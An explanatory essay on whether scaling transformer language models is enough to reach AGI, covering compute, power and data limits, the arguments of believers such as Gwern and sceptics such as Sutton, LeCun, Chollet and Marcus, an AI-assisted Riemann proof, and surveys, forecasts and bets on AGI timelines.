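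Developers have made deeper changes to attention. Sparse attention, which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses, calculates scores for only some of the earlier tokens. Hybrid models replace most of the attention layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), three out of four layers use a form of linear attention, which stores the preceding text in a table of fixed size, and the fourth uses ordinary attention. The hybrid design is mainly meant to reduce the computation that long texts require, and the model is still a stack of layers trained to predict the next token, though a purist could deny that it is a transformer.

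Astra's looped layers are a further departure. It is unclear whether these changes do more than save computation in the best models. Gundlach and colleagues found that their modern transformer got better with scale at nearly the same rate when they removed four of the improvements made since 2017, but they did not test mixture-of-experts models, hybrids or looped layers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the parameter counts, training text or full architectures of their leading models. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment without saying how much each contributed. Outsiders therefore cannot establish whether the best models of 2026 are ordinary transformers, or how much larger they are than those of 2024.

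### How much more scale is available

Training computation for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while, but only by taking a larger share of all chips, which developers also need to serve users.

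Power and money also limit scaling. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had about 946 megawatts for its computers. Ten of them would need the output of about ten large nuclear reactors, although newer chips do more work per watt. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to figures *Fortune* published in October, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Repeating that growth four times would bring their annual spending to nearly $8 trillion, so later increases in scale will have to come mostly from cheaper computation.

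Text could run short sooner. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of computation. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, or 19 times what Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2. That would be enough for a training run with about 370 times Kimi K2's computation, which companies would reach in a little over four years if computation grew 4.1-fold a year. The leading companies may be closer to the limit, since Kimi K2 was not the largest model of its year. Repeating text helps for a few passes, and the methods that got 5 to 13 times as much out of a small amount of text could postpone the shortage if they also work at this scale.

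Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text, and a model can generate its own attempts at them. In mathematics and programming, software can check the results with little effort. Many jobs have no such check, and an attempt can take weeks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages will slow progress but not stop it.

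## Who thinks scale is enough, who does not, and why?

Believers and sceptics mostly accept the same measurements. They disagree about what a larger model would still lack, and often about what "scaling" includes.

### Prediction as a route to understanding

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the best-known case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay published soon after GPT-3. The strong version of the hypothesis is that researchers need only find one architecture that works on nearly everything, then train ever larger networks of this kind on enough varied data. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks at once.

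Gwern explains why predicting text could have this effect. A program that guesses at random among 256 possible characters needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell words brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People manage about 0.7. The last part of the gap consists of rare mistakes that barely affect the average. Suppose a text says Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that can't connect the name with the pronoun has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit. Over a sentence of 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character. Mistakes about cause and effect or people's intentions are rarer still, so a model that keeps getting better at prediction must eventually stop making them.

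By this measure, models matched people years ago. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, has a predicted error of 2.85 bits per token, or 0.63 to 0.71 bits per character at 4 to 4.5 characters per token. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but Chinchilla plainly did not have human-level cognition. A model can match the human average by storing far more names and facts than any reader knows, which makes up for its poorer reasoning. Gwern had listed this among the reasons for doubt, writing that a model might absorb more and more facts "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition".

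Gwern also expected prediction error to fall by 28 per cent if a successor to GPT-3 used 1,000 times as much computation. The corrected Chinchilla formula, which includes a minimum error that remains at any scale, gives a fall of about 7 per cent. Gwern's forecast of what developers would build was more accurate. In 2020 Gwern asked whether they would soon discuss transformers 100 times larger, trained on video and images as well as text and combined with reinforcement learning. The answer in a note added in 2025 is "Roughly, yes." The systems that best support the hypothesis are examples of scaling in the wide sense, although the hypothesis began close to the narrow sense.

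The argument does not depend on the transformer. Gwern thought recurrent networks would probably have worked too, given enough computation. If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right, recurrent networks would have needed hundreds of times as much computation as transformers, so perhaps nobody would have tried.

### The Bitter Lesson

Believers in scale also cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but later holds them back, and that general methods that can use more computation then overtake those programs.

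Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search rather than on human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded 20 years later with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from data replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100-fold in ten years. But it changes little during a single research project, which Sutton thinks is why adding human knowledge looks like the only way to make progress.

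Sutton picked these four successes in hindsight, and the winning methods kept some built-in structure. He mentions that vision networks still use convolution, which looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. More importantly, the essay recommends search and learning in general, so it supports scaling up transformers only if they can keep making use of more computation, which Sutton doubts.

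### An enlarged primate brain

People who think scale is enough also have a biological argument. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel concluded in 2009 that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. If people evolved from monkeys mainly by gaining neurons, engineers might get from GPT-3 to human-level AI mainly by adding parameters.

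The best objection also comes from her data. With ten times as many neurons, a primate brain weighs about 11 times as much, but a rodent brain weighs about 35 times as much. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh tens of kilograms. The primate design can therefore grow in a way that the rodent design can't. Only experiments on transformers can show whether they resemble the primate design, because the success of primate brains isn't evidence either way.

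Small primate brains also have the abilities that sceptics find missing in transformers. A monkey learns from its own experience every day, so evolution did not have to enlarge the brain to add that ability. Sutton made a similar point in an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). He said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is "just a small veneer on the surface".

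### Sutton against language models

In 2026, Sutton said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the Bitter Lesson. They turned enormous amounts of computation into ability, but they learned from text written by people, and he expects the supply of that text to limit them. He loosely put the skilful use of language at 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence, without giving a way to measure it.

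Sutton thinks language models lack a goal and the ability to learn from experience while pursuing it. He told Patel that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. If a user's reply is surprising, the model's parameters stay the same. Patel objected that a model in training does what Sutton wants, since it predicts the next token and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the token is the model's own next action, so the model learns what to say but not how the world will respond. This is only partly right, because training text contains both sides of conversations and many reports of what happened after somebody tried something. Sutton's argument is stronger for deployed models, since they don't adjust to the replies they get.

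Patel also asked why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle. But he said that whenever researchers had started from human knowledge, they had become attached to it and lost to more scalable methods. That is a prediction about researchers and doesn't identify anything a transformer can't do.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the alternative. They hope to run an agent on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He would have the network learn a separate step size for each parameter, so that most parameters hardly change when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding units with random connections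 and retain the useful ones. Javed thinks this would require training a new model from scratch.

Separate step sizes alone would not have kept the two-parameter model from forgetting its first answer, because the new example would not have changed the second parameter at any step size. The team's 2024 *Nature* paper on adding new units mainly addressed a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton's proposed methods may be the right ones, but nobody has shown that they stop a large language model from forgetting.

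### Other missing ingredients

Yann LeCun thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, which predicts what will happen if a system takes a certain action. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, that he left Meta to build such models at his company AMI and considers language models a dead end. A good world model would leave out unpredictable detail. It might predict that a glass pushed off a table will break without predicting where every piece will land.

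According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026), LeCun argued in Seoul in October that the next breakthrough would not come from language models. He pointed out that no robot can do a new task without training and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. Those hours understate the experience driving takes, because the teenager has also had 16 years of practice at seeing and moving. But cars have also had far more than a few hours of training data, and they still can't drive themselves everywhere.

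LeCun objects to learning mainly by predicting text, not to attention. V-JEPA, a model his team developed at Meta, uses a transformer to predict abstract representations of the hidden parts of a video. If this approach succeeded, it would refute the narrow version of the claim that scaling alone is enough, but it would still use a transformer.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. A system with very many practised skills could therefore score low. He wants AI to assemble new programs for new problems, with neural networks guiding the search, and co-founded the company Ndea to work on this. In 2024, he complained that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry towards language models, a remark repeated in *Quote of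 the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). He said this before the first reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of his view of current systems.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 challenge Chollet's position. Astra needed about half as many actions as the median person, which looks like efficient learning. However, Chollet's definition also counts the enormous amount of experience that went into training Astra, so by that definition it could still be far less efficient than a person. The number of actions is the more relevant comparison for judging how a system copes with a new task now, while total experience is more relevant for judging how it learns from the beginning.

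Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules to reason reliably. Jeff Hawkins wants systems that learn through movement, as he thinks cortical columns do. No system built on his theory has come close to handling the range of tasks a large language model can, so its advantages remain largely unproven.

Steven Byrnes extended his 2020 argument in two June 2025 essays called *Foom & Doom*. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating people, while brains can keep developing new ideas for years without anyone to imitate. He expects a more brainlike learning method, not yet discovered, to overtake language models, possibly with surprisingly little computation. Someone can therefore doubt that transformers will scale to human level and still expect dangerous AI soon.

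### One or two more ideas

Some prominent researchers who helped make large models successful now take a middle position. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as possible because it would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. His view is closer to the strong scaling hypothesis than the view Gwern attributed to DeepMind in 2020 was. Gwern described that earlier view as the "weak scaling hypothesis", which holds that researchers would have to find the right algorithm for each part of a mammalian brain before scaling the whole.

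Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was one of the leading believers in scale in 2020. But in November 2025 he said that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research, because models generalised much worse than people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has bet that researchers will find another architecture as big an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. The same essay cites a proof about how much computation attention needs for long texts. That is a good reason to look for a more efficient alternative, but it doesn't show that a transformer couldn't reach human-level cognition.

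The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the dispute in 2023 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer argued that models had improved steadily with scale. The sceptic replied that, by one extrapolation, an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training and about 100,000 times more good text than existed. Patel gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

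The sceptic's estimate of the computation needed now looks too high. It is two billion times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and no developer could have increased computation that much in just over a year, yet models now produce new mathematics. The extrapolation assumed that a model would have to learn scientific writing by predicting text, and it left out reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. By 2025 Patel was more worried about continual learning. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person.

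### Two readings of the Riemann proof

The mathematics of 2026 was most difficult for those who think language models only imitate their training text. The title of computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) refers ironically to a 2021 description of language models as systems that merely recombine text by probability. Aaronson also notes that AI had already made progress on the problem. Under the hypothesis, certain zeros of a function lie exactly on a line, and AI had proved that they lie at most 3/8 away from it.

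The proof did not change Marcus's mind. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it does not mean AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. Other fields have no equivalent. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which was an impressive use of computation but did not lead to much else.

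The human guidance and the library both matter, and they rule out the claim that scaling a model was sufficient by itself. The points about Lean and Deep Blue are weaker. Lean mainly checks steps, and someone still has to find them. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software. Marcus counts the proof's supposed length of 250,000 pages against it, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. That is still too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians have learned little from the proof except that the hypothesis is true.

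*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a more alarming conclusion from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks the methods should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including improving AI. He also notes that a week before the proof, forecasters still did not expect one until 2035.

Marcus and Yudkowsky both attribute the success to having a reliable check, so they agree on more than their tone suggests. Sutton makes a more general version of this argument. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* describes a 2026 speech in which he divided discovery into three steps: producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He thinks a language model alone lacks the second step. But he attributes "true creativity and true discovery" to systems that have a built-in test, such as the mathematics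 program AlphaProof and the coding agent Claude Code.

This makes the proof compatible with what Sutton and Marcus had already said. LeCun had made a similar concession in Seoul, where he said that language models do well at mathematics and programming because both involve predictable sequences. But it is hard to call the steps of a proof predictable when mathematicians had failed to find it for 167 years, and Sutton's explanation is better. He told Sequoia Capital that in mathematics the effect of each operation is already known, whereas in the physical world a system must first learn what its actions lead to. He added that AI had no examples of learning a model and then planning with it, but suspected there might be a counterexample. MuZero is one. This DeepMind program learned to predict the consequences of moves in board games and planned with those predictions. Javed narrowed the claim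 to planning with abstractions that a system has discovered for itself.

### What surveys and forecasts measure

Sceptics most often cite a figure from a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

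It is unclear what the respondents were rejecting. "Current approaches" could mean only next-token training, or it could include reinforcement learning, which had just become important. A researcher who expected reinforcement learning to succeed where next-token training failed could reasonably have given either answer. Someone like Hassabis, who favours maximum scaling plus one or two breakthroughs, could also have answered "unlikely". Most respondents thought something had to be added, but the result does not show how much. The survey also predates every result of 2026.

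The definition of human-level AI can change forecasts by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been similar, but they were 69 years apart.

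Individual forecasts vary widely too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026, according to Voss. That was before Astra and the Riemann proof. In a July interview by Jin (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton cited an industry median of 2040 and said AGI could come ten years earlier or 20 years later, which gives a range of 2030 to 2060.

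Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, based his forecast on a trend measured by the research group METR, which estimates the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time. Length here means the time a person needs to do the task. It had doubled about every 210 days over the longer record, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Doubling every 210 days amounts to 3.3-fold growth a year, and doubling every 135 days to 6.5-fold. Greenblatt thought the recent pace was somewhat faster than before but noted that much more reinforcement learning and several very large training runs had produced no big jump.

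None of these dates is a forecast for scaling alone. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2034 may be counting on new algorithms, and one who expects it in 2050 may think scaling is enough but will take longer.

### A wager on the transformer

The AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a bet about the transformer architecture. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet that it would not.

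The play-money betting site Manifold has shown a 64 per cent chance that Frankle is right. One trader gave up a bet against him after concluding that researchers would mostly work on reinforcement learning rather than new architectures. In October 2025, 19 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave 98 per cent on a 2024 question with nearly the same terms.

With less than a month left in the bet, the main uncertainty is what "Transformer-like" covers. A related Manifold question, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, counts a model as a transformer if attention, including linear attention, is the main way it passes information between tokens. By that rule, a hybrid such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next is a transformer, and looping does not disqualify a model. A judge who insisted on the 2017 design might reject both hybrids and looped models. The bet is also harder to settle because the leading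 companies do not publish their full architectures.

Traders on that second question gave a 44 per cent chance that the first AGI would be a transformer. That is consistent with a near-certain win for Frankle, because transformers could still lead in January 2027 and be replaced before anyone builds AGI. The wager is only about whether they have been replaced by that date, so a win for Frankle would not show that transformers are enough to reach AGI.

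### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company launched Astra. Bauschard called Astra "proto-AGI", partly because it had not shown open-ended invention or superiority at most valuable work. ARC Prize also did not treat Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. All three had seen the same scores, so more test results of that kind are unlikely to make them agree.

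"Dead end" is a similarly loose term, since most of what sceptics ask for could be added to a transformer or built around one.

| Sceptic | Missing ingredient | Would the transformer have to go? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Learning from experience during use | Not necessarily, but the training method would |
| LeCun | A model of how the world responds to actions | No |
| Chollet | Search for new programs | No, the search could use one |
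| Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | No |
| Hawkins | Columns that learn through movement | Probably |
| Byrnes | A more brainlike learning method | Probably |

Someone who thinks scaling in the wide sense is enough could easily accept Marcus's ingredient, since Claude already works with Lean. Marcus would say this proves him right because the developers had to add a symbolic system, while the believer in scaling would say the model learned to use a tool.

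One of the narrower, factual disagreements is about how many valuable tasks can be checked quickly and reliably enough to train on. Yudkowsky thinks AI research can be, while Marcus doubts that these training methods will carry over to biology, business or robotics. OpenAI's agents do much better at some parts of its research than at others, so neither view fits perfectly yet.

Another disagreement concerns learning after deployment. Patel thought in 2025 that a language model could be the foundation for it, while Sutton expects a new design to make such models obsolete. If an ordinary transformer kept learning a job for a year without forgetting its earlier skills, that would be strong evidence against Sutton's view. Testing LeCun's claim requires a physical task, such as having a robot controlled by a model trained mostly on text try to learn an unfamiliar household task in a few hours.
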